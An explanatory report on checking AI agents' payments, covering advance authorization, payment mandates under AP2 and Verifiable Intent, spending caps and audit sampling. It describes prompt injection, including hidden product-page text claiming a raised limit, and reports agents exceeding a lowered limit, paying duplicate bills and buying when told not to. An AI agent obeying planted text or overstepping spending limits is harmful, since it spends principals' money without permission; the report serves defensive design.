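# Approving an AI agent's payments in advance or auditing them afterwards

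## What spending power is and when a payment can be checked

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions, such as placing an order, as well as answer questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop: the model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Once those tools include a card, an account, a digital wallet or a purchase order, the agent has spending power, meaning that it can commit the money of its principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out.

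A principal can check for wrong payments before or after the agent makes them. Ex ante authorization is a check that a payment must pass before the money moves, carried out by a person, a fixed rule or a second model. Ex post audit is a review of all or some of the payments the agent has already made, to correct errors, recover money and learn. Authorization takes time or attention for every payment it covers, including the good ones, whereas an audit doesn't delay good payments but lets some bad ones go through.

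### A family trip, from instruction to dispute

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a parent who tells an agent to book a family trip for under $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Every payment is properly authorized, and every seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

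The first chance to check a payment is in the instruction to the agent. The parent can give only a budget, or can add dates, a distance from the beach, and a condition such as requiring the agent to ask before making any non-refundable booking. Some payment systems store these terms as a mandate, a signed record of what the principal allowed.

The agent then searches and chooses. No money moves at this stage, so an interruption takes up little except the parent's time. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, arrange the steps as a ladder of commitment: recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout, purchase. They count an agent as committed from the cart onwards, because that is where it starts to act inside the transaction. The parent can have the agent stop at any step. At the shortlist the parent sees several options, while at checkout they see one finished order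 with its final price and terms, and have their last chance to refuse before anybody pays. The service described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) requires the user's approval before a purchase goes through.

Placing the order starts card authorization. The seller sends the card details to the cardholder's bank, and automated tests check that the card is valid and that the account is open and in good standing, with enough buying power for the purchase (Herbst-Murphy 2013, *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*). Anti-fraud controls also run during this process. Mastercard put its average network response time at 130 milliseconds in 2012. Card authorization is a form of ex ante authorization, but it is the banking system's own check and does not cover whether the flight is for the weekend the family wanted.

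The money moves after the payment is authorized. Sellers usually store their authorized card sales and submit them in a batch, typically at least once a day. In clearing, the card network sorts these records and passes each one to the right bank. In settlement, the banks exchange the funds. The amount can change before settlement. In a hotel example from Increase's *Card payment lifecycle*, a $100 hold falls to $20 because the guest has spent only $20 by checkout, and the $20 settles. The gap between authorization and settlement is often short. According to U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, the previous day's card payments to US federal agencies settle by 2 p.m. A parent who notices that same evening that the flight is for the wrong weekend may still persuade the airline to cancel before the charge clears.

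How long this gap lasts depends on the payment rail, the system that carries the money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) studies agents that pay in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows a currency. Once such a payment has settled on the blockchain, correcting the agent's work does not reverse it.

Delivery, the statement and the dispute window come next, though not always in that order, and each is an opportunity for an ex post audit. The card statement for a trip often reaches the parent before the holiday begins. It lists sellers, dates and amounts, which is enough to spot a double charge but rarely a badly placed hotel. Shimizu and colleagues note that some of what matters about a hotel can be learned only by staying there. The dispute window is the period in which a cardholder can ask the bank to reverse a payment through a chargeback.

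### Preventive and detective controls

Accountants have long chosen between the same two kinds of check, which they call preventive and detective controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines both in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). A preventive control is meant to avoid an unintended event, while a detective control is meant to discover the event after it occurs and correct it in good time. GAO treats timing as the main difference between them, and adds that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction follows. The correction can address the event itself or the process that led to it. An audit that finds a year later that an agent booked the wrong flights can't fix that holiday, but it may lead to better instructions for the next one.

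GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because these are generally the most cost-efficient, and to add detective controls where a risk calls for both. If no suitable preventive control is available, GAO says managers should make the detective ones stronger and faster. This is a general rule for federal programmes, and it may not suit an agent that makes many small, low-stakes purchases.

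Another GAO rule applies more directly to agents. Managers should divide authorizing a transaction, processing and recording it, and reviewing it among different people, so that no one person controls the whole transaction. An agent that picks the seller, pays, and writes the expense report holds several of these duties, so a review that relies only on the agent's report is weak.

The word "audit" also has a narrower sense in accounting. The State of New Jersey's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) separates internal audit from internal controls, which managers and staff carry out as part of routine work. Here, ex post audit of agents' payments includes both, whether a parent is reading a card statement or an auditor is sampling invoices.

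### Checks that fall between approval and audit

A principal who sets a standing limit, such as a monthly budget or a list of permitted sellers, approves a class of payments before anyone has seen them. *Provable Authority* (2026), which specifies a protocol for establishing who may authorize what, gives the example of a company whose agent may pay approved vendors within limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without asking anyone, but a $50,000 proposal to a new vendor goes to Jane, who delegated the authority. Her approval covers only that transaction and leaves the agent's limits unchanged.

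Standing approval long predates AI agents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the US rules on electronic payments, recognises "preauthorized" transfers, which a consumer approves once and which then recur at regular intervals with no further action. A household that pays its electricity bill this way knows who will be paid and how often. An agent with a budget chooses the seller and the timing itself, so one approval covers far more that the principal cannot foresee.

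*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, points out that rules about amount and recipient constrain each transaction but not cumulative spending or strategies that run over several steps. An agent with a ceiling of $500 per payment can spend $4,800 in twelve payments of $400 without breaking a rule. A limit on the running total would address this, but it would not test whether the twelve purchases made sense together.

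A payment can also be checked after the order is placed but before the money is final. Reid and colleagues recommend "clearance periods", a cooling-off time before transactions clear in which the principal can step in. Unlike a payment that needs approval, a payment on hold goes through if the principal does nothing. The principal therefore doesn't have to answer every request, but the seller faces some delay and there is a risk that nobody looks in time.

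### Three kinds of wrong payment

A payment can be wrong because nobody allowed it, because somebody allowed it by mistake, or because it stays within the limits but doesn't serve the principal's purpose.

Payments that nobody allowed include a thief's use of a stolen card and an agent's payment to a seller outside its permitted list. The legal definition may differ from the principal's. Under the CFPB's definition of an unauthorised transfer, a consumer who gives someone a card and authority to use it is fully liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed the authority, until the consumer tells the bank that the authority has ended. The rule covers transfers from bank and prepaid accounts and was written with family members and co-workers in mind. It defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, so it is unclear how the rule applies to a software agent.

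Mistaken permission is harder to catch because the error is in the rule that the check applies. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers when it meant $10,000. An agent that spends $15,000 at this point is within its permission. The company notices the mistake partway through the negotiation and lowers the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit and makes a payment that is no longer authorized. Reid and colleagues suggest having the agent seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal, which would have helped with both the mistaken limit and the outdated one.

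The family trip belongs to the last group. GAO counts duplicate payments and payments for goods never received as improper. The trip is closer to waste, which GAO discusses separately as spending that is careless, extravagant or to no purpose. Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". Shimizu and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's technical ability to transact from whether a given purchase is appropriate, and they use "overreach" for an agent doing more than people would let it do without asking.

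Their experiments give some reason to expect this kind of error even from agents that respect a budget. Sixteen models worked through shopping cases in fashion and hotel booking that varied one circumstance at a time. The models almost never bought an otherwise suitable item when it cost 20% more than the user's stated limit. Below the limit, under neutral or permissive instructions, they bought in more than 90% of cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit. They held back from non-refundable hotel bookings in 81% of cases when told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, but in only 10% when told just to buy the best match. The cases were constructed, so the percentages do not carry over to real shopping, but the pattern does suggest that agents respect a stated number far more reliably than a concern the principal left unstated.

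The checks along the timeline differ in which of these errors they can reveal.

| Check | Nobody allowed it | Allowed by mistake | Within limits, wrong for the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule before payment | Yes, if the rule is up to date and covers the breach | No, since the mistake is in the rule | Only where the principal wrote the purpose down as a condition |
| Person approving the finished order | Yes, if the person reads it | Often, because a wrong figure is visible | Yes, if the order shows dates, place and refund terms |
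| Review of the statement | Yes for unknown sellers and double charges | Only against a separate note of the intended limit | Rarely |
| Comparison of the delivery with the original request | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, but late |

The last comparison needs a record of what the agent saw when it chose, and that record may be poor. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready sellers' websites are for agents, notes that payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it. The agent may hold the only record of the terms it was shown. An auditor with only the signed payment cannot tell whether the airline's page said nothing about bags, which would be the seller's fault, or the page did mention them and the agent overlooked it, which would be the agent's.

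### Five quantities that decide the comparison

The error rate is the share of an agent's payments that are wrong in any of the three ways. It varies greatly between models. Chen and colleagues ran twelve models through 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment or budget errors. Across all twelve, 175 of 960 runs failed, and 119 of those failures involved a money error. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. About a third of the tasks were adversarial by design and the budgets were tiny, so these figures are better evidence of how models differ than of how often an agent errs in ordinary shopping.

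The size of the loss is what a wrong payment costs the principal, including knock-on costs such as a hotel room that is useless without the flight. The catch rate is the share of wrong payments that a check stops or finds, and it can differ for each kind of error. Delay is the time a good payment spends waiting for a check, during which a fare may rise or a room may go to someone else. The recoverable share is the fraction of the loss the principal can get back once the wrong payment is found, which may be close to nothing for non-refundable flights.

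## How a payment is authorized before it is made

Card authorization has never needed to check whether the cardholder wanted a particular purchase, because the cardholder clicked "buy" in person. When an agent clicks instead, the seller and the wallet need other evidence of what the cardholder allowed. Google announced an open standard for that evidence, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles and links them through two signed mandates.

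### Roles and mandates in AP2

The shopping agent searches for products, fills the cart and completes the purchase. The merchant supplies the goods and sets the price. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, manages the user's cards and releases the means to pay. The merchant payment processor handles the charge for the merchant. The trusted surface is a screen, such as one in a banking app or browser, where the user reviews what they are about to authorize and consents to it. Under AP2, the shopping agent is expected to run on a language model. The merchant, processor and credential provider may also use one, but the trusted surface must not.

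A single company may play several of these roles, or all five. The company behind a shopping agent could also run the trusted surface and the wallet. This is convenient, but it is in tension with GAO's rule on dividing duties, because the company would be checking its own work.

The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes a price or an item, the hash no longer matches, so a thief can't attach a mandate for one order to another. Only the holder of a private key can produce a signature with it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key was used to sign the text and that nobody has altered it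 since.

### Buying with the user present

In the mode that AP2 calls "human present", the user approves the finished order. A typical purchase runs as follows.

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items, the total and the terms.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's cards, drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays the mandates, confirms the user's identity, for example by fingerprint, and signs once the user consents.
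4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and releases a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this transaction.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which verifies the signature and checks that the hash matches its latest checkout.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout, and the charge goes ahead.

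Only the credential provider and, if it takes part, the card network run checks before the wallet releases the payment credential. The merchant and the processor run their checks afterwards, but before the money moves. The cardholder's bank then authorizes the charge as usual and can still ask the user for further proof of identity.

The mandates add fairly little in this mode because the user has seen the finished order. According to AP2, an ordinary web checkout could often replace the whole procedure.

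### Why the checks run in fixed code

AP2 requires every verification to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. This applies even to a merchant or wallet that uses a language model for other work. In its security chapter, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* bases this requirement on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows text planted on a web page or in a product description as if it were an instruction. It therefore treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

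Suppose a user has set a limit of $200, and a product page contains hidden text stating that the user has raised it to $500. A model deciding whether to allow a $450 order will read that text along with the real limit, and may approve the order because of it. Fixed code compares $450 with the $200 limit and rejects the order, whatever the page contains.

However, fixed code protects only the comparison. The shopping agent uses a language model to write the mandate from its conversation with the user. If the user asks for shoes under $200 including delivery and the agent drafts a limit of $220 to leave room for delivery, the code will enforce $220. The user can catch the error only on the trusted surface, so preventing such mistakes depends heavily on how carefully people read these screens.

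### Buying with the user away

Version 0.2 of AP2 added a "human not present" mode for purchases that can't wait for the user. One of its examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale.

Here the agent first states its interpretation of the request, and the user confirms it on the trusted surface. Next, the user signs "open" mandates, which contain constraints instead of a finished order. The mandates include the agent's public key so that other software can't use them. The user then leaves. When the agent finds a checkout that meets the constraints, it writes "closed" mandates for that order, signs them with its own key and submits them with the open ones. The credential provider and the merchant verify both signatures and check the order against the constraints.

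AP2 defines constraints on the merchant, the acceptable items, the payee, the card, the amount, the date of payment and how often the agent may reuse a mandate. The user can accept alternative items, for example by requesting one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. The order passes only if the cart contains the requested quantity for each request and nothing else. A cart with both red and blue shoes fails, and so does one with shoes but no socks.

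Such rules can't easily express everything in the concert request. Code can test the $1,000 limit, but it can't test "close to the main stage" unless somebody turns that into a list of acceptable ticket types. If the merchant can't tell whether an order meets a constraint, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order. It can also require confirmation when the request doesn't name a specific product.

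AP2 obliges only the merchant to check constraints on items, because the Payment Mandate that the wallet sees does not list the goods. A dishonest merchant could skip the check to gain a sale, although the signed mandates would be evidence against it in a dispute.

### An order that passes and one that fails

The sample data in AP2's documentation describe a user who wants one pair of gold limited-edition sneakers. The open mandates allow up to $200, permit one seller, Demo Merchant, and expire an hour after signing. The sample order costs $199 and passes. An otherwise identical order with $12 express delivery would fail.

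| Constraint | Limit the user signed | Standard delivery | Express delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $200 at most | $199 | $211 |
| Seller | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Item | One pair of the gold sneakers | One pair | One pair |
| Time | Within one hour | After 13 seconds | After 40 minutes |
| Outcome | | Wallet releases the token | Wallet refuses |

If a payment is refused, the credential provider returns a signed receipt with an error code, and the agent can try again with standard delivery before the hour is up. A $180 pair from another shop would fail because the seller is different, and the $199 order would fail 61 minutes after signing because the hour would have passed.

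The $200 limit in this example is an "amount range" in AP2, and it applies to a single payment. If the agent may reuse a mandate, the user can add a "budget", which caps the total spent under it. With a budget of $1,000, two payments of $400 pass, but a third fails because it would bring the total to $1,200. Whoever checks a budget has to keep track of every earlier payment under the mandate, which isn't necessary for checking an amount range.

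AP2 is less strict about orders placed at the same time. An agent must not present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous order. This rule applies to the agent's software, which should keep the signing key behind fixed code. Credential providers and networks may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. If an attacker got past the agent's software and submitted three $199 orders at once, a wallet that didn't compare them could release $597 despite a $200 limit.

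### Card tokens, session budgets and seller lists

A principal can limit an agent's spending without the full set of mandates, for example by restricting the card credential. A single-use token works for one purchase, so neither a thief who steals it afterwards nor a dishonest seller can charge it again. But an agent could still request a new token when the seller sends a second bill, and many of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested did pay such bills. Other tokens can be reused, but only at one shop. According to the vendor Eco, Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens limit a card to a single merchant, and Mastercard issues Agentic Tokens for a similar purpose.

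Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a service called AgentCore payments that lets agents pay for data, software services and content from a digital wallet. It became generally available in August 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). A developer opens a payment session with a spending limit and an expiry time. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 for 60 minutes, and the service denies any request made after the money or time runs out. Sessions can last from 15 to 480 minutes, according to AWS's *create_payment_session*.

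The service checks each request against the session's budget before signing the payment, and restores the deducted amount if the signing fails. Like AP2, it does this in fixed code. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that prompt injection can't lift a cap enforced outside the model, and recommends starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable.

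A session budget caps total spending within a session, but each new session has a new budget. Software that opens a session with a $100 budget every hour can spend $800 in eight hours, so the developer also needs to control how often sessions start. The budget doesn't restrict what the agent buys or from whom. To restrict purchases, AWS recommends routing paid services through a gateway that controls which tools the agent may use.

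A list of permitted sellers keeps the agent from paying fraudulent shops and unknown suppliers. It doesn't limit price or quantity, and a list that includes a general marketplace permits almost any product. Companies therefore usually need a spending limit as well, as in the earlier example of an agent that could pay approved vendors up to $5,000. *SoK* catalogues versions of these controls for blockchain payments. An allowance caps how much of a token an approved spender may move, while a programmable wallet can also limit the rate of spending or the cumulative total.

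### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard introduced a related standard, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026, having developed it with Google to work with AP2 and other protocols. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes the aim as a single record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the agent and the purchase that followed.

Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), builds this record in up to three layers. First, the credential provider signs a credential, valid for about a year, that links the cardholder and the last four digits of the card to a key on the user's device. The user then signs with that key to approve either a finished order, for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits within which an agent may act, for between 24 hours and 30 days. If the agent acts alone, it also signs the final payment for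 the card network and the final checkout for the merchant. These signatures are valid for about five minutes.

Much of this overlaps with AP2, which also has open limits and finished orders. Verifiable Intent mainly adds a stated lifetime for each signature and a chain that the card network can follow from the agent's payment back to a known cardholder. Both standards also let the agent withhold details that a party doesn't need. For instance, a merchant can confirm that it is on the user's list without seeing the other shops there.

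According to Mastercard's documentation, software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant, while product name, brand, colour and size are "informational context". One of its examples is a request for a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. If the agent buys a child's racket from that shop for $280, the order meets the limits on amount and merchant. Software would block it only if there were also a list of allowed items that didn't include that racket.

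Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords, in 2026. Verifiable Intent is going there too, as The Paypers reported. Two of the Alliance's working groups, on agent authentication and on payments, will continue the work on AP2. Google hopes that more companies will adopt the protocol if a neutral organization manages it. The specifications are still at early versions, 0.2 and 0.1, so details such as the list of constraints may change.

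### When the limit changes after signing

All of these checks compare an order with limits that the principal set earlier, and the principal may have changed their mind since. In the example from Reid and colleagues, the company cut the procurement agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 after the agent had checked its authority, and the agent then closed its deal above the new limit.

AP2 checks the order again at the moment of payment, but this may not catch a change in the company's spending limit. The verification steps that AP2 lists don't include asking the company whether the limit still stands. Suppose the company signs an open mandate for up to $20,000 in the morning, valid all day, and lowers the limit in its own purchasing system at noon. At three o'clock the agent submits an order for $15,000. The signatures are valid, the mandate has not expired and the order is under $20,000,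 so the wallet releases the token.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same failure in consumer shopping. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. Weeks earlier, the user gave the agent's software standing access to the shop, and the access token issued then still permits a checkout. The shop receives a valid token and completes the sale, because the company that runs the agent never sent the shop the instruction not to buy.

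Unless the principal can cancel a signature, an outdated limit stays usable until it expires, so shorter lifetimes reduce the problem. Expiry could take up to an hour in the sneakers example and up to 30 days under Verifiable Intent. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. That works well for a quick purchase, but an agent that waits a month for a price to fall needs either a month-long mandate or repeated renewals, which take some of the user's attention.

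The principal could also store the limit with whoever releases the money, so that lowering it once affects every later payment. AP2 encourages the makers of shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates, but a cancellation recorded only in the agent's software is little help if that software is at fault. Luitel proposes that the retailer check each purchase against a signed record of the current task, which can include "no purchase" as a limit.

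Verifiable Intent's limits describe the transaction but not the circumstances in which it takes place, according to a draft filed with the IETF, an internet standards body. The draft proposes a new set of constraints for circumstances that can change, including whether a venue is open and whether the account has funds at the moment of purchase.

### What a valid signature proves

A signature proves only that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text. A user's signature on a finished order is good evidence that they saw it. In one variant of AP2, the company behind the agent signs on the user's behalf, and the merchant has to trust that the company asked the user. When the agent signs alone, its signature shows that it chose the order. The user's signature on the open mandate shows that they allowed orders of that kind, but they have not seen the one the agent picked.

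*SoK* lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the open problems of agent payments. AP2's security analysis includes one such case, in which injected text leads the agent to choose a malicious product or simply a poor one. The merchant's signature guarantees that the offer is genuine and the constraints cap the loss, but neither ensures that the agent chooses well. AP2's documentation also presents signed proof of the user's intent as the answer to incorrect purchases caused by agent "hallucination". That claim is fair when the user signs the finished order, but too strong when the user has signed only a price, a seller and a deadline.

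The family trip from Wagman's example would pass all these checks if the parent had signed a $5,000 limit and a list of reputable airlines and hotels. AP2's date constraint applies to the day of the payment, not the weekend of the flight. The parent could name the exact flight as the only acceptable item, but they would first have to find it, which is the job they wanted the agent to do.

Developers can define new constraints, such as one that accepts only refundable fares. They need to specify the constraint's name, its data format and how to evaluate it. The airline also has to include its refund terms in the signed checkout in a form that code can read. If the merchant's software doesn't recognise a constraint, AP2 treats that constraint as failed. A parent who required refundable fares before airlines supported the constraint would therefore not end up with a non-refundable ticket, but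 the agent would have to ask them to approve every flight it found.

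## How payments are audited after they are made

An audit after payment can find errors that signatures and spending limits miss, such as the hotel 40 minutes from the beach, because the reviewer compares what the agent bought with what the principal asked for. Someone has to keep a record of each payment, select the payments to examine, judge them and respond to any errors.

### What the record needs to contain

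To judge a payment, a reviewer needs the principal's instruction, the options the agent considered, the order and the receipt. A card statement provides little more than the receipt. Under the auditability principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers log an agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Rejected options matter in shopping because a reviewer can call a $240 room a poor choice only if the record also includes the $180 room that met the same conditions.

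Companies need a longer record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes one file per payment that links the mandate, the budget, the seller's identity, the version of the spending policy, the quote, the payment, the delivery receipt, the reconciliation with the accounts and the outcome of any escalation. If a company lowers its agent's limit during a negotiation, as in Reid and colleagues' example, a reviewer needs the policy version to know which limit applied when the agent paid.

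It also matters who made the record. *Get In, Decide, Prove* grades evidence about a purchase by its source.

| Source of the evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's own record | The agent reports having seen these terms |
| An offer or checkout signed by the seller | The seller committed to these terms |
| A capture of the page by an independent witness | The seller displayed these terms at a stated time |
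| The payment processor's record | The amount, seller, time and status of the payment |

None of these shows whether the seller kept to the terms. In a pilot with an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service, the researchers found no record except the agent's own for any term they could settle before checkout. They stopped before paying, and a completed purchase might have added a signed confirmation.

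An agent's own record is weak evidence partly because its owner could edit it later. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log designed to expose such edits. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. An outside service also timestamps the log, which makes it hard to rebuild the whole chain unnoticed. The system is still being built and has no measured results. Even when finished, it would protect entries only after they were written, so it would not prevent the software from recording false ones.

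The log may also be incomplete, and a reviewer who samples only from it will never find a payment that the agent failed to log. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written by GAO and a council of US inspectors general, treats completeness as a separate test. An auditor checks that recorded expenses are real by picking entries from the ledger and looking for the invoices, but checks that the ledger is complete by starting from an independent source and tracing items into the ledger. For an agent's payments, that source can be the bank or card statement.

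### How many payments to check

Suppose a fraction f of an agent's payments is wrong. A payment picked at random is correct with probability 1 − f, and n such payments are all correct with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that a random sample of n contains at least one wrong payment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, which gives 300 here.

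| Share of payments that are wrong | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 299 | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The total number of payments hardly matters once it is large. A sample of 299 works about as well for a million payments as for 20,000. The same sample works somewhat better for a small group. If 10 out of 1,000 payments are wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them rises to about 97%.

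The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every wrong payment in the sample. A reviewer who spots only half of them needs to check about 598 payments for the same 95% chance of finding at least one, because only 0.5% of payments are both wrong and recognisable.

A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on industrial inspection, points out that a batch can contain faulty items even when the sample has none. If 1% of payments are wrong, about 1 in 20 samples of 299 payments will contain no errors.

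A principal who tolerates a few errors can set an acceptance number, c, which is the largest number of wrong payments a sample may contain without the batch failing. If the sample has n payments and a fraction f of the batch is wrong, the chance that the batch passes is the sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(n, i) f^i (1 − f)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With c = 0 this reduces to (1 − f)^n. In one of the chapter's examples, an inspector checks 51 items from a batch of 500 and accepts up to five faults. The batch passes about 96% of the time if 5% of its items are faulty, and about 20% of the time if 15% are.

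An auditor needs a sample of 226, almost half the batch, to tell a 5% error rate from an 8% one with similar confidence. A company would also need a large sample to find out whether a new model makes slightly more payment errors than the old one. Sampling in two stages can save some work. For a batch of 1,000, the chapter compares a single sample of 134 with a first sample of 88, followed by another 88 only if the first result is unclear. The two plans give nearly the same protection, but the second requires fewer checks on average.

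### Sampling by amount

Random sampling is good at finding common errors but is likely to miss a single large one. If an agent makes 9,999 payments of $20 and one mistaken payment of $50,000, a random 1% sample of the payments has a 1% chance of including the mistaken one, even though it makes up a fifth of the money spent.

In monetary unit sampling, auditors sample dollars instead of payments. Every dollar has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines whichever payment contains the selected dollar. A $1,000 payment is therefore four times as likely to enter the sample as a $250 one, as HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* explains.

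A common way to do this is to pick dollars at a fixed interval. The interval is the total amount divided by the sample size, according to *Selection*, which documents audit sampling software. In the example above, the total is about $250,000, so a sample of 100 gives an interval of about $2,500. Any payment larger than that, including the $50,000 one, is certain to be sampled. A $20 payment has a 0.8% chance, slightly less than it would have in a 1% random sample.

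Weighting by amount also helps when an agent splits its spending. If an agent makes twelve payments of $400 to stay under a $500 ceiling, a 1% random sample will include at least one of them about 11% of the time. A weighted sample with an interval of $2,500 gives each payment a 16% chance of being selected, which raises the chance of catching at least one to about 88%.

However, a report from the National Academies Press notes that the method, which an auditor named Stringer developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, assumes that errors are overstatements no larger than the recorded amount. Agents' errors can cost more than that. A $60 train ticket for the wrong day can waste a $900 hotel booking, but an auditor who samples by amount will seldom check the ticket.

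GAO/CIGIE also allow an auditor to examine every item above a set amount, sample the rest, and draw a conclusion about all the items. This is probably the simplest sensible plan for an agent that makes a few large payments and thousands of small ones.

### Flagged payments and random ones

A reviewer who knows which kinds of payment tend to contain errors can check those first. GAO/CIGIE suggest targeting unusual items (such as those on an exception report), items linked to risky parties, and items close to a particular date. A risk score can be used to target an agent's payments in the same way. It might rise for a new seller, a non-refundable order, or a second charge for something the agent has already bought. A simple rule could have flagged all the second charges that Chen and colleagues' agents paid.

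The results of a targeted review apply only to the payments reviewed. GAO/CIGIE call it incorrect to project those results onto the remaining payments. The reviewer still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate or to find out what the risk score misses.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments in a month and the score flags 500, of which 60 turn out to be wrong. The reviewer then draws 299 payments at random from the other 9,500 and finds three wrong, or 1%, which suggests that about 95 of the unflagged payments are wrong. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 275. Still, it is quite possible that the score missed more errors than it found.

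Random selection also helps against dishonest sellers, because they can't avoid it by changing the amount they charge. When buyers review payments above $100, a seller who works this out can charge $95 to avoid review.

### Judging a payment and responding to an error

To judge a payment fairly, an auditor has to consider what the agent could have known when it paid. If a hotel closed its pool the day after the agent booked a room, the agent made no mistake, but it may have made one if the booking page already had a notice about the closure.

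Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether an agent made a mistake. In the *Get In, Decide, Prove* pilot, one of the airline's policy pages stated that a booking cancelled within 24 hours carried no penalty, while another stated that part of the fare was not refundable. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an agent was wrong to treat that fare as refundable. If reviewers must mark every case "right" or "wrong", the totals won't distinguish disputed cases from clear ones.

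It is better to count undecided payments separately and report the error rate as a range. If a sample of 299 contains four wrong payments and 20 that the reviewer can't decide, the error rate in the sample is between 1.3% and 8%. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports its scores for sellers' websites this way. Two assessments scored 50 out of 100, but the researchers had evidence for 90% of the tests in one and only 15% in the other. The possible scores therefore ranged from 45 to 55 for the first and from 7.5 to 92.5 for the second.

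Once a reviewer finds an error, the principal can claim a refund, correct the instruction, tighten the agent's limit or withdraw its access to money. A refund corrects only one payment, and whether the principal gets it depends on the payment system and the seller. The other responses affect later payments, so the choice among them depends on what caused the error. If the request was vague, such as "a hotel near the beach", the principal should make it more specific, for example by setting a maximum walking distance. If the agent keeps paying duplicate bills despite clear instructions, it needs a stricter limit or a different model. If the agent may be following text that an attacker planted, the principal should withdraw access before investigating.

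The reviewer should also search past payments for the same error, because one wrong payment in a 1% sample suggests roughly a hundred overall. Any change to the model or the instruction makes earlier audits less informative, since the payments they sampled were made before the change. The principal will need a fresh sample to find out whether the correction worked.

### Deterrence, and who bears the penalty

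Audits of people do more than correct errors. They also discourage people from cheating in the first place. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave the standard economic account of this effect. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. If p is the chance of conviction, Y the gain, s the penalty in money and U the value the person places on money, the expected value of the offence is

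p × U(Y − s) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising either the chance of detection, p, or the penalty, s, lowers this value. For someone indifferent to risk, only the expected penalty, p × s, matters. Consider a seller who can make $1,000 by sending a false second bill. With a 4% chance of detection and a $20,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $800, so cheating is profitable on average. Raising the chance to 6%, or the penalty to $30,000, brings the expected penalty to $1,200, which is more than the seller would gain.

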